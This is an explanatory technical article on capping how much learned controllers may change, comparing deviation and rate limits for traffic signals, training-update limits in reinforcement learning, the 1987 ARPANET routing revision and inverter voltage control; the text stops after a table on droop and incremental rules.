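# Limiting how much learned controllers may change at each step in decentralised systems

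## What is limited, and around what?

A controller is a device or program that measures part of a system and adjusts something in response. A thermostat reads the temperature of a room and switches the boiler, and the cabinet beside a road junction times the traffic lights. Engineers usually write by hand the rule that links the measurement to the adjustment. Liang, Du and colleagues (2018) date the first attempts to train such a rule for traffic lights to the 1990s in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Light Control in Vehicular Networks*.

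A learned controller can pick up patterns that no engineer wrote down, but this also makes its next action hard to predict. Drivers, human operators and other controllers all have to deal with that action. One precaution is to keep a conventional plan running and let the learned controller make only small adjustments to it. An adjustment can be small relative to the plan or relative to the previous action. The two limits permit very different behaviour over a few minutes, because small changes from one action to the next can add up to a large departure from the plan.

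### One junction

Suppose a north–south road crosses an east–west road at a set of lights. A phase, in National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual*, is a timing unit that controls one or more movements of traffic; here one phase serves north–south traffic and another serves east–west. The north–south phase shows green for 40 seconds, yellow and all-red take 5, the east–west phase shows green for 40, and yellow and all-red take another 5. That makes one cycle of 90 seconds. If the next junction to the north lies 20 seconds' drive away, engineers will want its green to begin 20 seconds later, so that cars leaving the first light together reach the second on green. This time shift between the two cycles is the offset. (The manual measures offsets against a master clock, which for two neighbours comes to the same thing.)

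A fixed-time plan repeats the same signal durations every cycle. Such plans are still widely used because they are simple, cheap and stable to operate, according to *EvolveSignal* (2025). Here, the fixed-time plan is the baseline plan, and *b* is its north–south green time of 40 seconds.

A learned controller sets the green lights using a policy, a rule that turns what the controller observes (say, the queue on each approach) into an action. Reinforcement learning finds the policy by trial and error. The training program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each one. It shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. Liang and colleagues based their reward on the change in cumulative waiting time from one cycle to the next.

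The action differs widely between controllers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Signal Cycle Control with Centralized Critic and Decentralized Actors*, found that most recent controllers can choose any phase every few seconds. This is flexible, but the order of the greens becomes unpredictable, and drivers who expect a left-turn arrow after the straight-ahead green may not get one. Wu, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Batch-Augmented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Traffic Signal Optimization*, instead had the controller set the length of every phase once, at the start of the cycle. The order never changes, a countdown display can show drivers the time remaining, and existing signal hardware accepts the output. In the running example, which follows this design, the action *a_t* is the length of the north–south green in cycle *t*.

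Each junction in a city may have its own policy. Under decentralised execution, each controller acts on its own observations and receives nothing from the others while running. Wu and colleagues wanted this because data links between junctions can lag or fail. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) describes the common arrangement for training, in which the policies learn together in a simulator with access to one another's observations and lose that access once they run. Each controller must then treat neighbouring junctions as part of its surroundings and guess when their lights will next turn green.

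### Distance from the plan and distance from the last action

A deviation limit caps how far an action may lie from the baseline plan:

|*a_t* − *b*| ≤ δ

Wu and colleagues proposed this form for decentralised signals. Their policy produces a correction Δt between −δ and +δ, and the controller adds it to the planned green *b*. If *b* is 40 seconds and δ is 5 seconds, the green stays between 35 and 45 seconds in every cycle.

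A rate limit caps how far an action may lie from the action before it:

|*a_t* − *a_(t−1)*| ≤ δ

Liang and colleagues built a signal of this kind for a single junction. Once per cycle, their controller may lengthen or shorten one phase by 5 seconds from its current length. They feared that large changes between neighbouring cycles would make the system unstable. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (Liao, Yu and Yang, 2026) applies the same formula to the joints of walking robots, where the limit is more physical. Motors can turn only so fast, and a command that exceeds the limit may trip the overcurrent protection or permanently damage the joint. Each joint has its own δ; on the Unitree H1 humanoid, the hips can move 2.2 times as fast as the ankles. Someone has to choose the 5-second limit at a traffic light, because no hardware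 limit determines it.

A deviation limit always brings a rate limit with it, at twice the size. To get from one action to the next by way of the plan takes at most δ to reach the plan and at most δ to leave it again:

|*a_t* − *a_(t−1)*| ≤ |*a_t* − *b*| + |*b* − *a_(t−1)*| ≤ 2δ

Wu and colleagues note this bound, and the signal can reach it. A 45-second green is allowed to follow a 35-second one, which is a change of 10 seconds in one step. A rate limit of 5 seconds would forbid that change.

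The converse does not hold, because a rate limit of δ guarantees only that after *k* steps the action lies within *k*δ of where it started. If a green starts at its planned 40 seconds and grows by the permitted 5 seconds each cycle, after four cycles it lasts 60 seconds, 50% longer than planned. Nothing in the formula returns it to the plan. In the design by Liang and colleagues, the growth would stop at 60 seconds only because they set a separate maximum there. Their minimum is 0 seconds, so the same green could also shrink from 40 seconds to nothing in eight cycles.

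Rate limits are often combined with floors and ceilings of this sort. A more recent signal controller, in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (2026), also adjusts each green from its previous length, choosing from steps whose sizes grow exponentially, and keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum green. In Liao and colleagues' formula, the largest allowed increase is the smaller of δ and the distance left to the ceiling, so a green of 58 seconds under a ceiling of 60 can grow by at most 2 seconds. With a floor of 35 seconds and a ceiling of 45, the controller obeys both a deviation limit and a rate limit. For any rate-limited system, it therefore matters where the outer bounds lie and whether they are related to the plan.

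The plan itself may also change. *Signal Timing on a Shoestring*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, suggests at least four plans for a typical day: morning peak, evening peak, daytime and night. If the planned green rises from 40 to 55 seconds at the start of the evening peak, a controller with δ = 5 could go from 35 to 60 seconds between one cycle and the next. The 2δ bound applies only while the plan stays the same; when the plan changes, the bound increases by the size of that change.

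The effect of a cap also depends on which quantity it limits. According to the FHWA guide, a change in how a cycle is divided between phases generally goes unnoticed and a change of offset is fairly benign, but a change of cycle length is very disruptive until the signals have adjusted to the new cycle. Capping the change in each green does not by itself keep the cycle length constant. If the north–south green grows to 45 seconds and the east–west green shrinks to 35, the cycle stays at 90 seconds. If the east–west green stays at 40, the cycle becomes 95 seconds, and this junction falls 5 seconds further behind its northern neighbour every cycle. After four cycles the planned 20-second offset is gone and both lights turn green together, although no green has differed from the plan by more than 5 seconds. Wu and colleagues avoid this by requiring the same cycle length at every junction.

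### Limits on how fast a policy learns

Reinforcement learning has a third cap, also usually written δ, that concerns neither the plan nor the previous action. A training-update limit restricts how much the policy may change between two rounds of training. Its best-known form comes from Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*:

*D*_KL(π_old ‖ π_new) ≤ δ

Here π_old and π_new are the policies before and after the update, each treated as a set of probabilities over actions, and *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they agree. The cap is meant to keep learning steady, because the training program estimates the value of a new policy from data gathered with the old one, and the estimate is good only while the two remain close. The theory calls for capping the divergence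 in every situation, but Schulman and colleagues found that impractical and instead capped its average over the situations encountered under the old policy. A popular successor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), takes the ratio between the new and old probability of an action and gives no credit for pushing it outside the range 1 ± ε.

Such a cap does not restrict what a signal does in the street. For example, a policy might give 20 seconds of green to a short queue and 60 to a long one. After training, the policy no longer changes, so it satisfies any limit on training updates, but the green can still vary by 40 seconds between cycles. Conversely, changing a policy from "always 35 seconds" to "always 45 seconds" produces an infinite divergence, because the two policies never choose the same action, even though both stay within a deviation limit of 5.

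These limits are easy to confuse because the papers share notation. Schulman and colleagues use δ for the size of an update, Wu and colleagues for the distance from a plan, and Liao and colleagues for the change from the last action. Wu and colleagues also use Δt both for their own correction to the plan and, when describing the earlier design by Liang and colleagues, for the change from the current cycle. The justifications are similar too. Sun and colleagues point out that when several policies learn at once, each one's environment keeps shifting because the others are changing. They show that capping the sum of the policies' changes restores a guarantee of improvement. Wu and colleagues worry that a neighbouring signal may not respond as expected. Both concerns are about unexpected behaviour from other controllers, but the first applies during training in simulation and the second applies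 when the signals are controlling real traffic.

### Hard limits and penalties

Many designers who want gentle behaviour subtract a penalty from the reward instead of imposing a limit, for instance λ points for every second by which the green changes. If λ is worth 10 vehicle-seconds of waiting, a 20-second change incurs a penalty of 200 vehicle-seconds. A well-trained policy will still make that change whenever it expects to save more than 200 vehicle-seconds, for example by sparing twenty cars 11 seconds each. The penalty therefore discourages abrupt changes but does not prevent them. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that, in general, a weighted sum of reward and cost needs careful tuning and does not guarantee that a constraint holds. Wang and colleagues report the same problem with penalties on signal changes,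 where a slight adjustment of the weight can alter the behaviour of the whole system.

Some methods fall between a penalty and a hard limit. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning keeps a cost, added up over time and averaged over many runs, below a threshold. If a green light's duration stays the same for three cycles and jumps by 20 seconds in the fourth, it changes by 5 seconds a cycle on average, and would pass a test on the average. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) starts from a penalty on the change between successive commands and adds an explicit threshold, derived from how fast the aircraft's control surfaces can move. It enforces the threshold through a penalty weight that rises when the change is above the threshold and falls when it is below. Because the weight rises only after a command has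 exceeded the threshold, this is not a hard limit, although the formula looks like one.

A hard limit holds at every step. Liao and colleagues prove this for their method, in which a fixed formula converts any output of the neural network into an action inside the permitted range. There are several ways to build such a formula into a controller, and they differ in how well the policy learns, but with all of them, unlike with a penalty, the limit holds even if training goes badly. With δ = 5 around a 40-second plan, a network with random weights would still produce greens between 35 and 45 seconds.

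### What "trustworthy" covers

Wu and colleagues give three reasons for their limit, and each needs different evidence. The first is that signals should be "reliable and usually predictable". The second is that the bounded correction makes a decentralised system "more trustworthy". The third is that it cuts the risk of serious blockage, if other junctions respond unexpectedly, to "a tolerable level".

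Predictable behaviour concerns only the action. By the formula, a neighbouring controller that has the plan and δ can predict a green of 35 to 45 seconds without exchanging messages. This predictability is modest, since a signal that alternates between 35 and 45 seconds also qualifies. Drivers get much of their predictability from the fixed order of the phases and from setting the green before the cycle starts so that a countdown can display it, and a deviation limit adds little to either.

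Limiting how far a controller may depart from the planned green time does not bound the harm that results, such as a growing queue. Suppose 19 cars arrive from the east in each 90-second cycle and one crosses the stop line every two seconds of green. The planned 40 seconds let 20 cars through, which is enough. If the learned controller holds the east–west green at 35 seconds, only 17 or 18 get through, about one and a half are left over each cycle, and after an hour 60 cars are waiting, even though every green was within the limit. The limit bounds only how fast the harm builds up, at two or three cars a cycle compared with the plan. Bounding the harm itself would require a model of the traffic or a constraint on the queue. The survey by Kushwaha and colleagues includes many constraints of the second kind, such as a minimum distance between vehicles or a permitted voltage band. These restrict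 the state of the system, whereas a deviation limit restricts only the command.

A policy performs well if it does better than the plan or some other controller, usually on average waiting time. A policy that never corrects the plan is as predictable as the plan and gains nothing, while one that always corrects by 5 seconds in the wrong direction is nearly as predictable and makes traffic worse. The only way to distinguish a useful policy from these two is to measure its performance in a simulator or on the road. Even when the average is good, there may have been an hour in which 60 cars stood waiting on the eastern approach.

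## Why do controllers that decide separately disrupt one another?

A queue like that can build up at a junction with no neighbours. Controllers that share a system have another problem, because each one acts on conditions that the others are about to change. This problem occurred in computer networks long before learned controllers were common. A well-documented case is the ARPANET, the US research network from which the internet grew.

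The ARPANET split messages into packets, which computers called nodes passed along its links. Each node chose its own routes using a map of the whole network with a weight on every link. It found the path with the lowest total weight to each destination and sent all packets for that destination down the path's first link. From May 1979 the weight was a measured delay. Every ten seconds a node averaged the time packets had taken over each outgoing link, including the wait in the queue. If the average had changed enough, the node broadcast the new figure to all the others.

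This only partly matches decentralised execution, because the nodes were untrained and exchanged information while running. But each node broadcast only the delays it had measured, not the route it was about to choose.

### Two links between two regions

Delay is a sensible routing metric as long as it predicts the delay that packets will meet after the nodes have changed their routes. Khanna and Zinky (1989), in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric*, explain that delay is a good predictor on a quiet network, where queues are short and most of the delay comes from the length and speed of the line, which stay the same when traffic moves. On a busy network, most of the delay is queueing, which depends on the routes that the nodes are about to change.

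In one example, two regions are joined by two links, A and B, of equal speed and length. Most of the traffic between the regions happens to use A.

1. Queues form on A. At the end of the measuring period the nodes report a high delay for A and a low one for B.
2. Every node receives these figures and recalculates its routes straight away. B is now the cheaper way across for nearly all of them, so nearly all the traffic moves to B.
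3. During the next period queues form on B while A is almost empty, and the reported delays change places.
4. The traffic moves back to A. The swing continues until there is less traffic to carry.

At any moment, half the capacity between the regions is idle and the other half is overloaded. Each node calculates correctly from the delays it received, and would have gained by moving to B if no other node had moved, but the move fails because all the others make it too.

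Khanna and Zinky blame the swing partly on the range of possible costs. On lines of 56 kilobits per second, a busy line could cost 20 times as much as an idle one, so a path of 19 idle lines could have a lower total cost than one busy line. In a network that also had slower lines, the ratio could reach 127. There was also no limit on how much a cost could change from one report to the next, and the nodes all responded together because each treated a new report as urgent.

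The last cause, the nodes' simultaneous response, was hard to remove. A packet carried only the name of its destination, so it could travel in circles if the nodes along the way disagreed about the route. Letting the nodes recalculate at different times would have required packets to carry their whole path, which meant redesigning the forwarding system. The engineers therefore kept the simultaneous response and limited the size of the signal that triggered it.

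### The revision of July 1987

The revision changed only the cost that each node reported. The method for finding the cheapest path stayed as it was. An idle 56-kilobit line on land now cost 30 units, which counts as one hop, the length of one ordinary link. For such a line, the node arrived at the new cost in several steps:

- It converted the measured delay into an estimate of utilisation, the share of the line's capacity in use.
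- It averaged this estimate, half and half, with the previous average, so that one bad period counted for less.
- It turned the average into a cost. Up to 50% utilisation the cost stayed at 30 units, and above that it rose in a straight line.
- It capped the change since the last report at a little more than half a hop, or just over 15 units.
- It kept the result between 30 and 90 units.

A further rule suppressed any change smaller than a little less than half a hop, to save on reports.

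The cap limited how much a link's reported value could change at each step, and the value had to stay between 30 and 90. Going from the lowest value to the highest took about four reports, or some 40 seconds, whereas under the old metric it could happen in one. Even at the highest value, nodes treated the link as only three hops long. A source whose next-best path was one hop longer would leave a busy link early, while a source with a much longer alternative would stay.

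Khanna and Zinky estimated the effect from the ARPANET's map and its peak-hour traffic in July 1987. They varied the cost of one link at a time, held all the others at one hop, and averaged the results over the network. An average link lost all its routes once its cost reached four hops. The old metric reached that cost when the link was about 75% full, but the new metric was capped at three hops, so an average link would never empty. If a link's normal traffic filled 75% of its capacity, the old metric would set its cost at four hops and drive away more than 90% of the traffic, while the new one would set it at two hops and drive away less than 30%.

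### Why the swing shrinks but may not stop

Suppose a link would carry a steady load at a cost of 50 units, and its present cost is 42. For simplicity, this example leaves out the averaging and lets the cost rise by at most 17 units and fall by at most 16 at each update. At 42 the cost is too low, and the link attracts so much traffic that the formula gives a new cost of 70, but the cap allows only 59. At 59 the cost is too high, so traffic leaves and the formula gives 34, but the cap lets the cost fall only to 43. The cost then goes to 60, back to 44, and so on. Without the cap, it would have jumped from 42 to 70, more traffic would have left, and the return swing would have been larger.

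The cap limits the length of each step, but each new cost still reflects the traffic that the previous cost produced. If a single permitted step carries the link past its balance point, the next step brings it back. The steps can't shrink as the link approaches balance, because the rule against small changes blocks any step much shorter than half a hop. The link settles only if the formula happens to give a cost close to the one already reported.

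According to Khanna and Zinky, the new metric's narrower range, not the cap, made the network stable. In their model, the old metric settles only if it starts close to the balance point. Otherwise it swings between its extremes, and the link alternates between overload and idleness. With the new range but no cap, the metric would have avoided that instability but swung much more widely than it did. The cap reduced the remaining swings, and the averaging made them slower.

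Even when changes in cost are capped, a lot of traffic can still move at once. When two paths are equally long, a difference of one unit can move all the traffic that has a choice between them. Khanna and Zinky call this the epsilon problem, and they address it with the unequal steps of 17 and 16 in the example. Because the cost falls by one unit less than it rises, it increases slightly with each swing, and links with the same load end up with slightly different costs. Large flows are harder to handle because all packets from one node to another take the same path. A flow big enough to fill a link therefore moves all at once, however gradually the cost changes. The revision worked best where traffic consisted of many small flows.

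### Before and after

BBN, the company that designed the revision and employed both authors, compared peak hours in May 1987 with peak hours in August.

| Network-wide figure at peak hours | May 1987 | August 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between nodes (kilobits per second) | 366 | 414 |
| Round-trip delay (milliseconds) | 635 | 339 |
| Path actually taken (hops per message) | 4.91 | 3.70 |
| Shortest possible path (hops) | 3.97 | 3.24 |
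| Time between a node's reports (seconds) | 22 | 26 |

After the change, delay fell by almost half although traffic rose by 13%. Packet losses from congestion also fell sharply, and Khanna and Zinky put the gain in effective capacity at 25%.

Part of the improvement came from messages having less far to go in August. The shortest possible path, which depends on which nodes are exchanging messages and which links exist, fell by 18%. If delay were proportional to distance, the shorter paths alone would have reduced it from 635 to about 519 milliseconds, roughly two-fifths of the total fall. This estimate is crude, but it fits Khanna and Zinky's judgement that shorter paths account for part of the fall and steadier routing for most of it. The ratio of actual to shortest path, which allows for the difference in distance, improved from 1.24 to 1.14.

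The comparison also had no control group, since the whole network changed over at once, and all parts of the revision took effect together. The figures are good evidence that the revision as a whole helped, but the only evidence of how much the cap contributed comes from the model.

### Policies trained against particular neighbours

The ARPANET's engineers based the routing rule on the forecast that the next ten seconds would resemble the last ten. A learned policy also relies on forecasts, but it learns them during training from how the other controllers behaved then.

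Suppose two controllers each send a flow over link A or link B, and a queue forms whenever both choose the same link. During training, the second controller picks A nine times out of ten, so the first learns to pick B and meets a queue one time out of ten. If the second controller then switches to picking B nine times out of ten, the first meets a queue nine times out of ten, even though the links and its own policy have not changed.

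In general, let *s* be the state of the system, *a_i* the action of controller *i*, and *a_(−i)* the actions of all the others, whose policies together are π_(−i). The chance that controller *i* sees the system move to state *s′* is

*P_i*(*s′* | *s*, *a_i*) = Σ π_(−i)(*a_(−i)* | *s*) · *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a_i*, *a_(−i)*)

with the sum running over everything the others might do. The physical rules *P* are fixed. But *P_i*, which is all that controller *i* can learn from its own experience, changes whenever π_(−i) does. Researchers call this non-stationarity. De La Fuente, Noguer i Alonso and Casadellà (2024), in *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result during training as a moving target: each update to one policy changes which policy is best for the others, and the policies may go on adjusting to one another without ever settling. This is the swing between links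 A and B again, with policies in place of routes. The limits on training updates that Sun and colleagues studied address it at this stage.

When training ends and the policies stop changing, controllers no longer face a moving target, provided that every controller runs the policy the others trained with. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, point out that most successful methods rely on this assumption, and that it makes a team fragile when a member malfunctions. The assumption can break when a sensor fails, an operator switches one controller to its fallback, or a technician retrains one controller and not the rest. Whereas an ARPANET node measured the delays again ten seconds later, a policy that has stopped learning may repeat the same mistake for as long as it runs.

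### When a team member fails or deviates

Controllers that each work properly can still fail badly together. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated kitchen in which two cooks must settle on one of three recipes without communicating. Agents succeeded in every episode with the partner they had trained with, but in only 18.75% of episodes with unfamiliar partners. Some of these failures came from choosing different recipes, but agents that had settled on the same recipe often failed too. Biswas and colleagues suggest that partners who learn together develop private signals, which are habits unrelated to cooking that no outsider shares.

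Training agents with partners whose policies stay frozen prevents the two sides from developing signals together. Across six methods, the success of agents trained this way fell by only 5 to 28 percentage points with unfamiliar partners. This somewhat understates the difficulty of working with unfamiliar partners, because the same procedure had produced those partners from different random starting points. Training with frozen partners does not solve the problem if those partners are too simple. Agents that had encountered only partners with fixed habits succeeded about 95% of the time with such partners, but those using established methods succeeded only 35 to 56% of the time with partners that adapted in return.

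A team's training conditions matter just as much when a member drops out. Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, simulated drones that collect readings from sensors on the ground. One policy trained only in teams of five and another in teams of one to eight, with no drone failures during training. Both were then tested on missions that began with five drones, any of which might fail at any step. As failures became more likely, the first policy's success rate fell sharply, while the second's stayed high. The second policy had already trained in teams of four, so losing one drone from a team of five left a team size it could already handle. Adding failures to the training brought no consistent further benefit.

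The test conditions were easy, however. The drones shared their positions over a reliable link, and a failed drone vanished from the others' observations at once, so those observations always showed which drones were left. A controller under decentralised execution receives no such notice. A neighbour that keeps running but does the wrong thing is also harder to detect than one that disappears. Lamenza and colleagues trained each policy only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gap.

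Wu, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather*, found that controller failures did little harm in a small simulated power network that storms could cut off from the main grid. They trained five controllers, each in charge of one battery. The average daily cost rose from $35.18 with all five working to $37.16 with one out of action and $37.95 with three out, an overall increase of 8%. The amount of demand that the network had to disconnect fell slightly. Generators and the remaining batteries could make up for the missing ones, and the batteries interfered little with one another because power reached each point by a single path. The same method did far worse on a second network with many interlocking paths, where its most expensive day cost 5.7 times as much as on the first, even with no failures. The researchers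 attribute this to the more complicated dependencies between points in the second network. The harm from a failed controller probably depends on those dependencies too, but they report the failure test only for the simpler network.

One remedy is to train the team with simulated failures. Mguni and colleagues add a program to the training that decides which member should malfunction and when. The program is penalised for each malfunction, so it learns to cause them where coordination matters most. The faulty member then acts at random or as harmfully as possible while the others learn to cope. In tests with malfunctions, teams trained this way did better than teams trained by the ordinary method. In a combat game, the score rose by 115% in a team of three and by 9% in a team of eight, which fits Mguni and colleagues' observation that one failure does more harm in a small team. These figures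 are averages over three training runs.

A deviation limit narrows what a controller's neighbours can do, rather than preparing the controller for anything they might do. If every neighbour's green lasts between 35 and 45 seconds, a training program can cover that whole range, and no private habit can depend on a green of 70 seconds. None of these studies tested such a limit, but a much larger study is relevant. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drones, traffic signals and voltage control in power grids, disturbing what the agents observed, what they did or the environment itself. When a disturbance did little damage, the teams that performed best without it also tended to perform best under it. This link weakened as the damage grew. If a deviation limit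 keeps the damage small, ordinary test results should be a better guide to how a team copes with disturbances.

In the same experiments, Li and colleagues also found that a team's robustness to small disturbances of every agent poorly predicted its robustness to a larger disturbance of a single agent, which limits how far that reasoning applies. A deviation limit produces the small, widespread kind of disturbance, because every controller may depart slightly from its plan. A row of traffic signals that copes well with five seconds of variation at every junction may still cope badly if the lights at one junction fail.

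## How much disruption can a limit rule out?

Even if every signal in a row works properly and keeps each green within 5 seconds of its plan, two neighbours can depart from the plan in opposite directions, and can do so again in the next cycle. For cars on a road, we can calculate the worst case with simple arithmetic.

### A road between two junctions

In the running example, a road leads north from one junction to the next. Suppose it has two lanes, and one car per lane crosses the stop line for every two seconds of green. Each second of green then lets one car onto the road at the southern junction and one car off at the northern junction. When both greens last their planned 40 seconds, 40 cars enter and 40 leave every cycle. Suppose also that a long queue always waits south of the southern junction, so that cars use any extra green there, and that the road has room for 40 more cars than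 it ever holds under the plan.

With δ = 5, the worst combination is a 45-second green at the southern junction and a 35-second green at the northern one. Each cycle, 45 cars enter the road and 35 leave, so it gains ten cars and takes at least four cycles, or six minutes, to fill. If the controllers could depart from the plan by 30 seconds, 70 cars could enter while 10 left, and the road could fill within a single cycle.

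In general, if *s* is the number of cars that cross per second of green and *R* is the spare room on the road, then

cycles until the road is full ≥ *R* / (2*s*δ)

This bound holds for any policies, as long as both signals obey the cap. It doesn't weaken as the row gets longer, because only two signals control this road. A third learned signal that let in traffic from a side street would add its own share to the bound.

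After the fourth cycle, cars that cannot move forward stop inside the southern junction and block the east–west traffic too. The cap only delays this blockage, and the six minutes are useful only if an operator or a monitoring program detects the growing queue and intervenes. Even then, returning both signals to the plan after three cycles leaves 30 extra cars on the road, because the plan lets out only as many cars as it lets in.

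With a rate limit of the same size, the road can fill sooner. The southern green could grow to 45, 50 and 55 seconds while the northern one shrinks to 35, 30 and 25. The road would gain 10 cars in the first cycle, 20 in the second and 30 in the third, and would fill during the third. The excess after *n* cycles can reach *s*δ*n*(*n* + 1) cars, so it can grow with the square of the time until the greens reach some outer bound.

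Whether a deviation limit prevents the blockage depends as much on the plan as on the cap. If the planned green at the northern junction were 50 seconds instead of 40, the learned controller could cut it only to 45. At most 45 cars would enter per cycle and at least 45 could leave, so the excess could never build up. The limit therefore prevents the blockage altogether when the plan has at least 2*s*δ cars per cycle of spare capacity downstream. However, providing that capacity means taking green time from other traffic, and at rush hour there may be none to take.

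### Falling out of step

Junctions with unequal cycle lengths also drift out of step, as in the earlier example of a 95-second cycle beside a 90-second one. Even a much smaller difference adds up. If the southern junction runs 92-second cycles while the northern one keeps to 90, they are 40 seconds out of step after 20 cycles, or about half an hour.

The northern light then turns green 20 seconds before the southern one instead of 20 seconds after it. Its 40-second green ends just as the first cars reach it, so the whole group has to wait, even though no cycle was more than 2 seconds too long.

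Unlike a queue, this error eventually corrects itself. After 45 of the longer cycles, a little over an hour, the southern junction has slipped by a full 90 seconds, so the two signals are back in step before they start to drift apart again.

The worst case requires every error to be in the same direction. If each cycle were equally likely to run 2 seconds long or 2 seconds short, the typical slip after 20 cycles would be only about 9 seconds, because the errors would mostly cancel. But a learned policy that sees the same heavy traffic in every cycle will probably make the same choice each time, so steady drift is more realistic. A cap on each cycle allows both patterns equally, but a cap on the running total of departures would restrict steady drift more. A controller that had reached that cap by running long would have to run short before it could run long again.

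### Ten controllers and one shared error

The controllers on the road above made things worse by acting in opposite directions. Controllers can also cause trouble by all doing the same sensible thing. Imagine ten controllers that measure the same error *x*, such as a voltage that is too high, and can each reduce it. At every step, each subtracts 0.3*x*. One controller alone would shrink the error to 0.7*x*, then to 0.49*x*, and soon to almost nothing. With ten acting at once,

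*x*_(t+1) = *x_t* − 10 × 0.3*x_t* = −2*x_t*

The error doubles and changes sign at every step. Each controller's gain, the size of its response per unit of error, is 0.3, so the ten controllers have a total gain of 3. The error dies away if the total is between 0 and 2, which means an individual gain between 0 and 0.2.

Each correction is now capped at δ. This is a rate limit because a correction changes the controller's output from its previous value. The table starts from an error of 2, with all quantities in units of δ.

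| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.3, no cap | 2 | −4 | 8 | −16 | 32 | −64 |
| Gain 0.3, capped | 2 | −4 | 6 | −4 | 6 | −4 |
| Gain 0.15, capped | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.13 | −0.06 |

In the second row, when the error is 6δ, each controller would subtract 1.8δ, but the cap allows only δ. Ten such corrections move the error by 10δ, to −4δ, and the next ten move it back, so the error keeps swinging indefinitely. The starting point determines where the swing lies, but its width is always 10δ. Only an error of exactly zero stays where it is. The capped costs on the ARPANET swung in a similar way.

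The system in the second row is bounded, meaning that the error stays within a fixed range, but it is not stable. In a stable system, such as the one in the third row, the error dies away once the disturbance that caused it has passed. The cap makes no difference in the third row, because no controller would correct by more than δ even without it. The cap would matter for a large error. From 52δ, both capped versions would take five steps to come down to 2δ, and would then continue as in the table.

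A designer might accept the swing if 10δ is small enough. But the swing's width is the cap multiplied by the number of controllers, so halving the cap while doubling the number of controllers leaves the width unchanged. And if an outside disturbance raises the error by more than 10δ at every step, the ten capped controllers cannot fully offset it, and the error grows without bound.

No single controller's records need show that anything is wrong. Ghai, Madhushani and colleagues (2022), in *A Regret Minimization Approach to Multi-Agent Control*, give an example with two controllers that each pick a number and share a penalty of

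(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + 0.1(*x*₁² + *x*₂²)

Suppose two controllers share a penalty that is lowest, at zero, when both pick 0. If they instead alternate together between 1 and −1, the penalty is 0.2 each round. If one had stayed at 0 while the other kept alternating, the penalty would have been 1.1 each round. Both controllers therefore do very well on the usual test, which compares a controller with the best fixed choice it could have made, even though together they could have reduced the penalty to zero. Ghai and colleagues solve this by having each controller learn only from the slope of the penalty at the current point. They prove that the team's shortfall against the best joint policy then cannot exceed the sum of the individual shortfalls, apart from small error terms in the version for physical systems. Their method assumes that each controller sees what the others did, which decentralised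 execution does not allow.

A policy can also be accurate at each moment but unstable over time. In *Fully Decentralized Policies for Multi-Agent Systems*, Dobbe, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2017) trained local policies to imitate the decisions that a central program with full information would make, with electrical grids as one application. The central program solved each moment separately, so they warn that applying the learned policies repeatedly may lead to instability. They leave open when this will happen.

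### How inverters steady a voltage

For one task on electrical grids, researchers have since worked out conditions that rule out such instability. A distribution network carries power from a substation to homes and businesses, usually along lines that branch like a tree. Heavy demand lowers the voltage along a line, and solar panels raise it. The voltage must typically stay within 5% of its rated value. Utilities have traditionally corrected the voltage with mechanical equipment that switches a few times a day, which is too slow to handle the changes caused by clouds passing over many solar panels.

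Inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, can respond much faster. They use reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Injecting reactive power raises the nearby voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Most distribution networks have no real-time data links, so each inverter often responds only to the voltage at its own connection point. *Stability Analysis and Design of Local Control Schemes in Active Distribution Grids* (Eggli, Karagiannopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes such local schemes as cheap and scalable.

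The inverters still affect one another through the lines. The standard simplified model is

*v* = *Xq* + *v*_env

Here *v* lists the voltages at all the connection points, *q* lists the reactive power from each inverter, and *v*_env is what the voltages would be without the inverters. Each entry *X_ij* of the sensitivity matrix *X* is the change in voltage at point *i* per unit of reactive power at point *j*. *Reverse and Forward Engineering of Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks* (Zhou, Farivar and colleagues, 2018) shows that this entry depends on how much of the path from the substation the two points share. Two inverters far out on the same branch share most of their path and affect each other strongly, while inverters on branches that separate at the substation do not affect each other.

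The most common local rule is droop control, in which an inverter opposes the present voltage error with an output proportional to it. The inverter's loop gain is the number of percentage points by which its response to a 1% error moves the voltage, and it equals the inverter's slope times the line's sensitivity. An incremental rule instead starts from the inverter's present output and adds a correction proportional to the error. The table shows the voltage error, in per cent, under both rules for a single inverter on a line whose voltage would be 4% too high without it.

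| Rule | Loop gain | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (droop) | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.75 | settles at 2.67 |
| Direct (droop) | 1.5 | 4 | −2 | 7 | −6.5 | 13.75 | growing swings |
| Incremental | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | settles at 0 |
| Incremental | 1.5 | 4 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | settles at 0 |

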